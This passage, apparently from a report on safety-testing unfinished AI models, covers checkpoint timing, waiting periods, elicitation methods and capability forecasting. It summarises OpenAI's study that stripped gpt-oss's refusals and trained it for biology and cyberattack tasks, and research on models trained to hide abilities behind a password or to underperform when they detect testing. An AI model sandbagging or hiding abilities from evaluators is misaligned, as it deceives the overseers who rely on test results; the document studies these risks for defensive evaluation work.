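- The longest permitted time since the last full assessment has passed.

Developers can also screen runs before they start. The Forum describes a threshold of training computation below which developers can skip the assessments, with exceptions for specialised models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. If a planned run might go well beyond existing models, assessors can work out the likely dangers in advance and have the full tests ready. A warning halfway through a run is of little use if the company then needs two months to build the test that would confirm it.

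As of April 2025, Frontier Model Forum members had begun building dashboards that show such indicators in real time, but this was not yet established practice. The Forum cautioned that nobody could reliably predict how a gain on a benchmark would translate into real-world ability.

### When a run has no fixed end

A rule that requires a test "after post-training" sets a clear time for it only if post-training ends. Reinforcement learning can continue for as long as the model keeps improving and the developer has computing power to spare, as with Olmo 3. A company could also take a copy for internal use every week while the main run continues. The required test might then happen months after people had started relying on the model.

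Effective compute is a poor guide at this stage because the same amount of computation may bring a large gain on one set of tasks and almost none on another. Calendar time is easier to measure, and the old limits of three or six months of fine-tuning were based on it, but a developer that doubles its computing power can do twice as much training in a month.

A developer could test whenever the computation spent on reinforcement learning has doubled, and at least once every few weeks. Doubling alone would mean only six more tests between step 1,000 and step 64,000, and the last gap would cover half of the run. The time limit keeps that gap from becoming too long.

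Developers can time some tests by what happens during training. Reinforcement learning records how often the model succeeds, and a sudden rise in success on long tasks is a good reason to test. Adding a new group of training tasks, for example in computer security, or giving the model a new tool, such as internet access, is also a good reason. The developer should also test a checkpoint before it is used for anything outside the training run, however unfinished it is.

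### Waiting before internal use

A different approach is to make developers wait a fixed time before using a model, whatever the tests show. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers take checkpoints throughout training and file each one's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, so the auditor can later confirm which model is in use without holding a copy. The developer could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of calendar days had passed. Wang suggests starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents, take longer to find.

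The rule would cover a whole family of models once any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a minimum level of ability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

Training could continue throughout the wait. Wang considered blocking it but concluded that developers would then test fewer checkpoints, since each one would hold up the run. Methods would also keep improving during the delay, so the next model could make a larger jump when training resumed.

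The proposal is appealing because the waiting period starts at a definite moment, even in a run with no fixed end. It also applies to internal use, which a delay before public release does not cover. For this reason, *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a developer who delays release should also delay development and internal use.

But a waiting period doesn't guarantee good testing. A company could file a hash and do very little for ten days, which is already much shorter than the four weeks that the EU Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so every small update would need a new wait unless the rule exempted "sufficiently similar" checkpoints, a term someone would have to define. Filing a hash also takes little effort, so a developer could file one every day and, after the first wait, always have a recent checkpoint ready for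 use, while its testers examined only a few of them.

Coverage depends on judging that one model is substantially more capable than another, which itself requires a test. The auditor would also need a way to find checkpoints that the company had used without filing. Because training continues during the wait, the wait does not protect against theft of the weights or harm that a model causes while still in training.

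Anthropic has adopted a narrower version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for limits on how fast AI systems can speed up AI research. He proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can assist with that research, and Anthropic committed to 14 days. According to the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the period begins "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and rules out only research to improve future models. Other internal uses can begin at once, and the start date is unclear for a model whose training never fully stops.

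Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of waiting with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. These figures depend on the assumptions of one forecasting model. They also measure how much a wait slows progress, and even a wait that barely slows it could give testers enough time.

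### Which checkpoints to keep

Engineers may save a checkpoint every hour or two in case of a crash, then delete most of them. The testing rules that METR collected don't specify which checkpoints a developer should keep. A tester who discovers a new ability can find out when it appeared only if the developer still has the checkpoints from that period.

A sensible rule is to keep all recent checkpoints until the next round of tests is complete. If the scores have changed little, the developer can delete most of the checkpoints in between. If an ability has appeared, testers can look for when it emerged by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Searching 64 checkpoints this way takes about six tests, provided the ability doesn't come and go.

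Some checkpoints are worth keeping for longer:

- The last one before and the first one after each change of stage, data or training method, so that testers can see what the change did.
- A regular series across the whole run, closer together at the start, where basic mechanisms can form within the first 1 or 2% of training.
- Every checkpoint that had a full assessment, went into internal use or became a candidate for release.
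- Those on either side of an unexplained jump or fall in scores.

Testers need only the weights, which take up far less space than the optimizer state. Twenty full checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 would take up about 1.9 terabytes, while the weights alone would take up about 260 gigabytes. A developer can therefore keep the weights for most of the series and save the optimizer state only at points it might want to return to, such as the start of a new stage. If a warning sign appears later, the developer can go back to one of those points and train differently.

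Each copy also needs a record of its date, its hash, the data and settings in use, and the exact prompts and tools used in any test. Without this record, a later tester can't tell whether a different score comes from a change in the model or in the test. Every extra copy must be protected from theft, which is a reason to delete checkpoints that no longer serve a purpose.

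## Getting an unfinished model to show what it can do

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining usually scores lower on a test than its knowledge would allow. The learning rate is still high, so each training step changes the weights a lot and leaves random errors that annealing would later smooth out. The test may also require skill at following instructions, which a finished chatbot has practiced and the checkpoint has not. Testers can correct for much of this without finishing the run, using methods that range from simple arithmetic on saved weights to a substantial separate training run.

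### What the missing annealing hides

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured how far a raw checkpoint falls short of a model that completed its training on the same number of tokens. They trained small models on 20 or 40 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate as in any complete run. They then took checkpoints at the same token counts from a run planned for 160 billion tokens. They gave all four models the same brief fine-tuning on 100,000 examples and tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table also gives the models' average scores on six simple multiple-choice tests.

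| Model | Multiple choice | MATH level 1, one attempt | MATH level 1, any of 16 attempts | MATH level 2, one attempt | MATH level 2, any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run, 20 billion tokens | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| Full run, 40 billion tokens | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

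On multiple choice, the checkpoints score about a third of a point below models trained in full on the same amount of text, a gap a tester could easily ignore. The gap is much larger on the maths problems. Given 16 attempts at each level 1 problem, the 40-billion-token checkpoint solved about half as many as its fully trained counterpart. The checkpoints' score also fell from 11.44 to 9.38 between 20 and 40 billion tokens, which might mislead a tester into concluding that the model was getting worse at maths. The full runs show no such decline.

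Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the parts of the training schedule a checkpoint has not yet been through, mainly the fall in the learning rate. The brief fine-tuning did not close the gap. Their models had at most 4 billion weights and solved few of the problems, so the size of the gap may differ in larger models.

### Annealing branches

The most direct remedy is to anneal a copy of the model. The developer copies the checkpoint and its optimizer state, trains the copy briefly while lowering the learning rate towards zero, and then tests it. Meanwhile, the main run continues at the high learning rate.

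The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run for a Japanese model with 8 billion weights in which the team made three branches and lowered the learning rate in each. The branches ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and in each one the scores rose rapidly once the learning rate began to fall. The team kept the last branch as the official end of that phase of training, so the work on it was not wasted.

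A branch can be short. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports scores from just before and just after an annealing phase of 14.2 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the model's training. The model's MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1, but its scores on several easier tests barely changed or fell slightly. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it went from 81.4 to 80.6, so it is worth testing the raw checkpoint as well as the branch.

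The text the branch trains on matters a great deal. If the developer plans to finish training on selected data, as the Olmo team did, a branch annealed on ordinary web text will reproduce the falling learning rate but not the change of data. A tester worried about biological weapons should use the planned final mixture, or one richer in biology to find the worst case.

Long annealing phases are harder to reproduce when testing an unfinished model. NVIDIA decayed the learning rate over the last 5 trillion of Nemotron 3 Super's 25 trillion training tokens, and repeating that for every test would be impractical. A shorter decay is feasible, but it may understate how capable the model will be after the full one.

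### Averaging nearby checkpoints

Developers can imitate annealing without any further training by averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints:

θ_avg = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

Here θ₁ to θₙ are the weights of n checkpoints saved at equal intervals. To see why this resembles a falling learning rate, take four checkpoints A, B, C and D. Their average can be rewritten as

A + ¾(B − A) + ½(C − B) + ¼(D − C).

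The average thus keeps three quarters of the movement from A to B, half of the next and a quarter of the last. A falling learning rate also shrinks later steps more. The match is only approximate, because a model that had really taken smaller steps would have computed each following step from a different point. *WSM* (2025) works out this connection in general and shows how to turn different decay schedules into averaging weights. In *Extra-Merge* (2026), however, equal weights gave a lower and steadier loss than weights that favoured recent checkpoints.

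*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether averaging checkpoints can substitute for annealing. The researchers continued training one copy of a model at a constant learning rate and annealed another, each for 250 billion tokens, then averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate copy. Early in training, the averaged model clearly outperformed both copies, and the paper concludes that averaging can match annealing at any point in the run.

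*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes using checkpoint averaging on a large run. Scores from single checkpoints were noisy while the learning rate was constant, so instead of doing separate decay runs, the team averaged checkpoints over windows of three different lengths and took the best result each time. Once the real decay began, the single checkpoints gradually caught up until they scored almost the same as the averages. This would be expected if averaging had already been providing the benefit of annealing. The team found averaging most effective as a substitute for short decays.

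Averaging checkpoints requires only their weights, so an outside tester can do it without the optimizer state. It requires several checkpoints saved close together, which gives developers another reason to keep a checkpoint's neighbours until they have tested it. Averaging cannot add knowledge from text the model has not yet been trained on.

### Brief fine-tuning on a fixed set

Testers can briefly train each checkpoint on the same set of example answers before testing it, so that it learns to answer in the form the test expects. Annealing and averaging don't teach this. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model with 7.4 billion weights, describes such tests on checkpoints from the end of general pretraining through 600 billion tokens of midtraining.

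| Test after brief fine-tuning | Skill | End of general pretraining | End of midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition maths | 35.83 | 74.12 |
| HumanEval+ | Short programs | 43.29 | 73.78 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 29.57 | 72.64 |
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 44.17 | 72.63 |

The team acknowledges a flaw in the comparison. The last checkpoint went through the fine-tuning set three times and the earlier ones twice, so the third pass may account for part of the gain. Comparisons between checkpoints should use the same data, number of passes and other settings for each one.

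Fine-tuning can also lower a score. Raw ZGCM-1 checkpoints from the last part of general pretraining averaged 59.5 on a sample of MMLU questions, well above the fine-tuned score of 44.2 in the table. The two tests may have used different settings, but a difference that large is a good reason to record the raw score too.

The strongest argument for these probes is that they can detect progress when raw scores have stopped moving. *No Second Run* (2026) describes the training of 801-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, on 11.8 trillion tokens. Its developers fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on a set of 6.3 billion tokens, mostly maths, science and code. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, the average raw score stayed near 61, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the raw average stayed near 65, while the fine-tuned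 average rose from 70.5 to 72.9. A safety team that saw only the raw scores might have decided nothing had changed and put off its next full assessment.

These gains are modest, and the developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints could be due to chance. The raw and fine-tuned averages also cover different tests, so only the direction of change is comparable.

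The same team measured how quickly models improve as fine-tuning continues. For most models the score grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of data:

s(N) = b + k × log₁₀(N/N₀)

In this formula, s(N) is the score after N units of data, b is the score at the first measurement, N₀, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. The data needed to reach a target score s* is N₀ × 10^((s* − b)/k). Suppose one model starts at 20 and gains 10 points per tenfold increase, while another starts at 10 and gains 20. To reach 50, the first needs 1,000 times N₀ and the second needs 100 times N₀. For a dangerous capability, the formula roughly estimates how much data a thief would need to turn a stolen checkpoint into a harmful tool. The developers of 801-30B-A3B used it to compare different models and left applying it to checkpoints from a single run for future work.

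It isn't always clear whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or taught it. If a few hundred examples are enough to bring out the ability, the model probably had most of it already, but fine-tuning on billions of tokens could have taught the model a good deal. The difference matters for working out when a model gained an ability, or for forecasting from fine-tuned checkpoints when one will emerge. It matters less for judging what a thief could do with a stolen model, since the thief could fine-tune it too.

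### Taking the best of several protocols

The developers of 801-30B-A3B gave each checkpoint the same questions under several protocols, which are ways of asking questions and scoring the answers. In one, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. In another, they put solved examples in the prompt, and in a third they asked the question alone. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the protocol that gave the best result changed during training. A tester who used only one protocol could mistake a change in how well the format suits the model for a change in ability, so the team took the highest score at each checkpoint.

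Taking the highest of several scores biases the result upwards, because some of the highest scores will be due to luck. A model that only guesses on 100 four-option questions scores 25% on average. If it takes the test in four independent ways, its best score will average between 29 and 30%. For a safety test, overestimating a capability is less harmful than underestimating it. A tester can avoid the bias by using half of the questions to choose the protocol and the other half to measure the score. Every checkpoint should get the same set of protocols, or a later one may look better only because testers tried harder with it.

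Long tasks pose a further problem because a model that merely continues text can't easily operate a computer. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) presents a method called ASAP for testing such abilities before post-training. The researchers applied it to nine checkpoints from five stages of pretraining, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They report that they could use it to tell the stages apart and to identify which parts of the agent's behaviour had improved.

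### Refusals and deliberate training

Refusals can hide what a model can do. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore ask developers to test a version that never refuses, which they call a pre-mitigation model because it has no safety measures. A stored checkpoint from before the safety training may work. But developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so no such checkpoint exists and they have to make a "helpful-only" version specially.

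Labels for these versions can be unreliable. Bowen and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" models without stating how often they refused, and that some Meta models tested "without guardrails" still refused requests. Testers should measure the refusal rate and publish it with the score. They should do the same after brief fine-tuning, since a set of ordinary chatbot answers may contain refusals and teach a checkpoint to refuse when it didn't before.

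A version that never refuses may still lack practice at the dangerous task, so some testers also train it for that task. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, argues that all leading developers should do this. At the time of the post, only OpenAI had committed to it, and public evidence that it had followed through was limited. OpenAI published a detailed example in August 2025.

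### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI was about to publicly release the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, and would then be unable to withdraw them or stop people from training them further. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore took a near-final checkpoint of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and made it as dangerous as they could in biology and computer security. They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff, good tools for reinforcement learning, data from the relevant field and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

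The researchers first removed the model's refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it expert data, including lab protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For security, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. They held back the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

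The biology training made a considerable difference, partly because the model stopped refusing. The released version refused every long question about the stages of creating a biological threat and so scored zero, while the trained version beat the human expert baseline. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in lab protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the main biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3, another of its models, to be below its "High" capability threshold. The two models performed about equally on average on another set of tests, which SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped to run.

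The security training achieved little. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and ended three points below o3's. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. Wallace and colleagues note that the original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and that web browsing helped in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from poor general work habits, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches.

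The team also tried training on another model's successful solutions and letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. They estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but it would probably deter an intruder who needs to avoid notice on a live system.

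OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after this training, gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in security. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The conclusion is fairly well supported for an attacker with the assumed budget and 2025 methods, because OpenAI used its own best training tools and the model still mostly performed below o3.

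The study does not rule out everything an attacker might do. The training sets were small, and the security set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools were basic, although other researchers had found that groups of cooperating agents do better. Nobody tried adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. The model card describes the security results as likely lower bounds. METR, SecureBio and an academic expert reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

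Today's leading models are far more capable than gpt-oss or o3, so the study's design is now more useful than its scores. Applying it to an earlier checkpoint would need some care, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive RL, which probably left little for the extra training to add. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has had no RL, so the same training could raise its scores much further, but if it still failed, that would be weaker evidence about the finished model. The extra training is also too expensive for routine use.

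### Signs that a test has missed an ability

A tester can never prove that elicitation was complete, but one good reason to keep trying is a ranking of checkpoints that changes with the test protocol. If a test captures what the models have learned, a checkpoint that beats another on raw scores should usually beat it after fine-tuning too. For 801-30B-A3B, the rank correlation between raw and fine-tuned scores (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.80 among 13 earlier checkpoints and only 0.44 among 10 later ones. In the earlier group, the checkpoint with the best raw score came third after fine-tuning, and the one that came sixth rose to first. Differences between neighbouring checkpoints were small, so chance explains some of the reshuffling. But a correlation as low as 0.44 makes raw scores a poor guide for choosing which checkpoint to assess fully.

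A large gain from a few examples is another warning that a test has understated a model's ability, because a handful of demonstrations can't teach a complex skill from nothing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately hid abilities by training models to perform like a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability. If ten examples in the prompt, or a few hundred in fine-tuning, sharply raise a checkpoint's score, the earlier score mostly reflected how the model was tested, and more effort may raise the score again.

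It also helps to compare multiple-choice tests with tasks that require a full answer. The lack of annealing in Qi's checkpoints hardly affected their multiple-choice results but clearly affected their results on maths problems. The two kinds of task can also require different methods to draw out an ability. In another of the experiments on hidden abilities, prompting was enough to recover them on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task one of the models recovered only after fine-tuning. A tester therefore cannot assume that a prompt that works on multiple-choice questions will also work on programming. A checkpoint that knows the facts about a dangerous task but fails to carry it out may lack the practical skill, or it may only need training in the form of the task.

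The record of failed attempts can help show why a model scores low. If it fails because it misreads a tool's output or runs out of time, as gpt-oss often did, better tools or more practice might be enough. A model that succeeds once in 16 attempts but rarely on its first try already has some of the ability. A score that rises when the tester adds random noise to the model is more worrying, because noise should lower the score of a model that isn't holding back. The rise suggests that the model is underperforming on purpose, perhaps because it has detected that it is being tested.

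Without such checks, a low score is evidence only about the protocol that produced it. If a checkpoint fails a task in 100 independent attempts, its success rate with that prompt and those tools is probably below 3%. That limit may no longer hold if someone anneals the checkpoint on relevant text, removes its refusals, or spends a million dollars on training it further.

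## Forecasting the finished model from pretraining checkpoints

Even a thorough test of a checkpoint measures only what the model can do at that point in training. To estimate what it will be able to do at the end of pretraining, a forecaster has to extrapolate from the checkpoints tested so far. Test scores often rise too abruptly to extrapolate directly, so the standard method first forecasts the loss, which changes more smoothly, and then predicts the score from that loss.

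### The two-step forecast

The first step fits a curve to the losses measured so far. A common choice is

L(D) = E + A × D^(−α)

where D is the amount of training text and E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. A sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and α sets how quickly the gap closes.

The second step needs another curve, fitted to earlier models or checkpoints that have both a loss and a test score. For a multiple-choice test, forecasters often use an S-shaped logistic curve:

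score = c + (h − c) / (1 + e^((L − L₀)/s))

Here c is the score from guessing, h is the highest score the model could reach, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and s sets how gradual the rise is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 1.70 + 2.0 × D^(−0.3), where D is the number of training tokens in billions. The test score rises from 25% to a maximum of 90% as the loss falls, with its midpoint at a loss of 1.90 and a scale of 0.03.

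| Training tokens (billions) | Loss | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.20 | 25% |
| 300 | 2.06 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | 35% |
| 3,000 | 1.88 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 1.83 | 85% |

The loss falls by 0.14 between 100 and 300 billion tokens, but the score barely moves. The score rises by more than 30 points between 1,000 and 3,000 billion tokens, even though the loss falls by only half as much as it did in the earlier interval.

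On the steep part of the curve, a small error in the loss forecast causes a large error in the score forecast. If the final loss is 0.05 higher than forecast, an error of less than 3%, the final score is about 70% instead of 85%.

Errors of that size are easy to make because losses from early in a run provide little information about the floor. In this example, curves with floors of 1.60 and 1.80 can both pass exactly through the losses at 100 and 1,000 billion tokens, and at 300 billion they differ from the true curve by less than 0.01. Yet they forecast final losses of 1.81 and 1.86, which correspond to scores of about 87% and 77%.

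A forecast of the annealed model should use losses from annealed branches or averaged checkpoints, because losses from raw checkpoints aren't comparable. If the developer plans to change the training data near the end of training, the curve fitted to the earlier data no longer applies.

### When the test is still at chance

At 300 billion tokens, the invented model scores 25.3%. Luck typically moves a score by 1.4 points on a test of 1,000 questions, so this result is indistinguishable from guessing. The forecaster therefore has no evidence about the loss at which the score will rise, and can't predict the final score even with a perfect forecast of the final loss. If the midpoint of the rise were at a loss of 1.80 or 1.70 instead of 1.90, the score at 300 billion tokens would look the same, but the final score would be 44% or 26% instead of 85%.

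A first score above chance only loosely constrains the forecast. The 35% score at 1,000 billion tokens also fits a gentler curve, with a midpoint of about 1.87 and a scale of 0.05, that ends near 70%. Determining the curve's shape takes several scores from its rising part, and by then much of the warning time has passed.

Smaller models can supply the missing evidence if they trained on the same data and have already passed the critical loss, since Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes scored much the same at the same loss. But a run meant to produce the best model yet will reach lower losses than any earlier model, so if an ability first appears at those losses, there are no earlier models' scores to forecast it from.

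A model too weak to do a task from a few examples in the prompt can often do it after fine-tuning on the task, and more task data lets still weaker models succeed. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on different amounts of data and noted how capable a model had to be, at each amount, to score above chance. They then fitted a curve to those points and extended it back to predict how capable a model must be to succeed with only a few examples in the prompt.

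The team tested the method on four benchmarks for which larger open models had already shown the jump, including MMLU and a set of school maths problems. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times the compute would score above chance. If this also held within a single training run, a tester could predict the rise as early as about a quarter of the way through. The method predicts when a score will start to rise, but not how high it will go. It also requires good training examples of the task, which are hard to obtain and risky to keep when the task is dangerous.

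### Predicting what a model will memorise

The closest public test of predicting a finished model's behaviour from a partly trained one concerns memorised text. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) imagined an engineer whose training data contain a few passages, such as personal details, that the model must not memorise. If the model is going to memorise them, the engineer wants to find out early enough to stop the run before spending most of the money.

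The team used Pythia models and the same 32-token test of exact recitation as Eichin and colleagues. They compared what each checkpoint had memorised with what the finished model had memorised, using only text that the earliest checkpoint had already trained on. Precision is the share of the checkpoint's memorised passages that the finished model also memorised. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorised passages that the checkpoint had already memorised. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 12 billion weights.

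| Share of the run completed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 91.5% | 57.5% |
| 45% | 91.3% | 64.1% |
| 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 72% | 91.6% | 80.9% |
| 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

A passage that the model had memorised a sixth of the way through training was very likely to still be memorised at the end. But at that point the model had memorised only half of the passages it would eventually be able to recite, so engineers could not assume that a passage it hadn't yet memorised was safe. This share, called recall, passed 90% only when the developer had already used 86% of the computation. Low recall matters because a missed warning produces a finished model that leaks private text, whereas a false alarm wastes a partial run. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code.

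Partial checkpoints also predicted poorly for the compute they used. A finished Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights takes a bit less than 60% as much compute to train as the 12-billion-weight model, and its recall was 79.5%. The larger model's checkpoint at about the same compute had a recall of 71.1%. When Biderman and colleagues compared predictors at equal compute, the smallest model was the best choice for any amount above roughly 10% of the full run. This qualifies the finding, cited in a 2026 position paper by Biderman and others, that checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller finished models.

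The percentages come from small models reciting passages, which is not a dangerous capability, so they won't carry over to other abilities. But a checkpoint's success will probably still be stronger evidence about the finished model than its failure, at least for tasks that require every step to succeed. If a checkpoint can already do something dangerous, the developer should expect the finished model to do it too, but the developer still needs to test the finished model for dangerous capabilities the checkpoint lacks.

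### Precursors inside the model

A forecaster can look for an internal change that regularly comes before the ability, instead of extending a curve. Howe tried this on the copying ability that induction heads provide, using the formation of a previous-token head as the precursor. The public series have only one run for each configuration, so Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, all on an artificial language.

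The copying ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. Runs in which the precursor formed early also gained the ability early, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point. A rule based on the loss falling below a threshold chosen in hindsight ranked the runs equally well. But it typically gave only 50 steps of notice, so it was detecting the change as it happened. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that a signal gives useful warning.

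Howe's rule forecast that the ability would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the precursor. The forecast held for all 15 runs that Howe had kept aside and, with the rule fixed in advance, for all ten runs of a wider model and nine of ten in a different artificial language. These are good results, but the task was easier than it sounds because all 30 original runs gained the ability within 1,750 steps of one another. Anyone who had seen a few of them could have guessed the middle of that range every time and never missed by more than 875 steps.

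To measure false alarms, a researcher needs runs in which the ability never appears. Howe made some by removing repeated text from the data, so that copying wouldn't help the model predict text, and others by using a single-layer model, which can't form induction heads. None of these runs triggered a false alarm. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token helped the model make ordinary predictions. In ten runs on this language, with copying still blocked, the previous-token head formed anyway, and the simple rule gave ten false alarms. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour, gave none. In runs where the ability did appear, the stricter rule triggered a median of 1,900 steps beforehand.

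The fixed delay of about 975 steps did not hold when the learning rate changed. Halving the rate made the delay 2.27 times as long. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the ability typically appeared at 1.19 times the step of the warning, and Howe's forecast interval ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times. For a warning at step 5,000, the rule forecasts the ability at step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. In all five new runs at an untried learning rate, the ability appeared within the forecast range.

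In a less successful part of the same study, monitors failed after a change of training method. This part used 466 runs of small networks that first memorise their training examples and much later learn the general rule. The monitor that best avoided false alarms gave 10,400 steps of warning on familiar runs, but it failed when Howe changed how the networks trained. The new method altered the features the monitor had relied on to avoid false alarms. Another signal had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed on new runs, where it turned out to be detecting the change of method rather than the coming ability.

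Nobody has shown that this approach works on a large model. It requires a known precursor, and researchers have found one for copying repeated text but not for planning a cyberattack. It also requires many comparable runs, including some in which the ability never appears, but the developer of a frontier model has only one run. Howe suggests that developers build a collection of blocked runs at smaller scale. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without biology documents come close to this.

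### Probes and weight statistics

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, used a different internal signal. Their probe is a small network that receives a checkpoint's internal activity as the checkpoint processes a question, and estimates the chance that the checkpoint would answer correctly. To train the probe, they had a checkpoint answer each of several thousand questions eight times and recorded how often it succeeded. The trained probe could then make estimates for new questions without the checkpoint writing any answers. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, this cut the time for a round of six tests from 47 minutes to 3.

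Accuracy here is the chance that the probe ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained at step 200,000 scored 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final pretraining checkpoint. Results were similar for Apertus, an open Swiss model with 8 billion weights, where a probe from step 400,000 scored 0.74 at step 2,627,000. Using the loss on each question instead of a probe gave only 0.58. Loss is therefore a weak baseline for predicting individual questions, but this result has little bearing on the two-step forecast, which predicts an average score from an average loss.

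Liu and colleagues describe the early probe as forecasting later performance, but it needs the later checkpoint's internal activity as input, so it can't predict the performance of a checkpoint that doesn't exist yet. It is useful because it reduces the compute needed for each test enough that a developer can test very often and catch a sudden change soon after it happens. Part of its success may come from recognising hard questions, since a question that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the next.

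The probe was less reliable when the model changed sharply. When the team damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, its average score fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe predicted a fall only from 52% to 46%. The team did not test a sudden improvement, which is the change that would worry a safety tester. Training the probe also requires examples of success, and a checkpoint that always fails at a dangerous task provides none.

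Researchers can use weight statistics to forecast the later performance of a model still in training, but the evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026) studied nine collections of these networks, each containing 147 to 2,560 models. For each checkpoint, they calculated simple statistics of the weights, such as their average, spread and range. They combined these with the accuracy and loss so far, and trained a predictor on completed runs from the same collection. When forecasting five passes through the data ahead, the best predictor that used weight statistics beat an established method for extending accuracy curves in all nine collections, reducing the typical error by a median of 21.5%.

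They then used the forecasts to decide which runs to stop early. In the three most varied collections, when they stopped the runs with the lowest current accuracy, the best remaining model finished 6.4 percentage points behind the best model in the original group. Ranking runs by forecast final accuracy, using only the accuracy and loss history, cut the gap to 0.5 points. Adding the weight statistics reduced it to 0.2, so most of the improvement came from making better use of the accuracy and loss history.

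The weight statistics may have worked partly because they revealed how wide each model was. Städeli and colleagues note this possibility, since models in two of the collections differed mainly in width. A developer with one large training run also has no collection of related finished models from which to learn the pattern.

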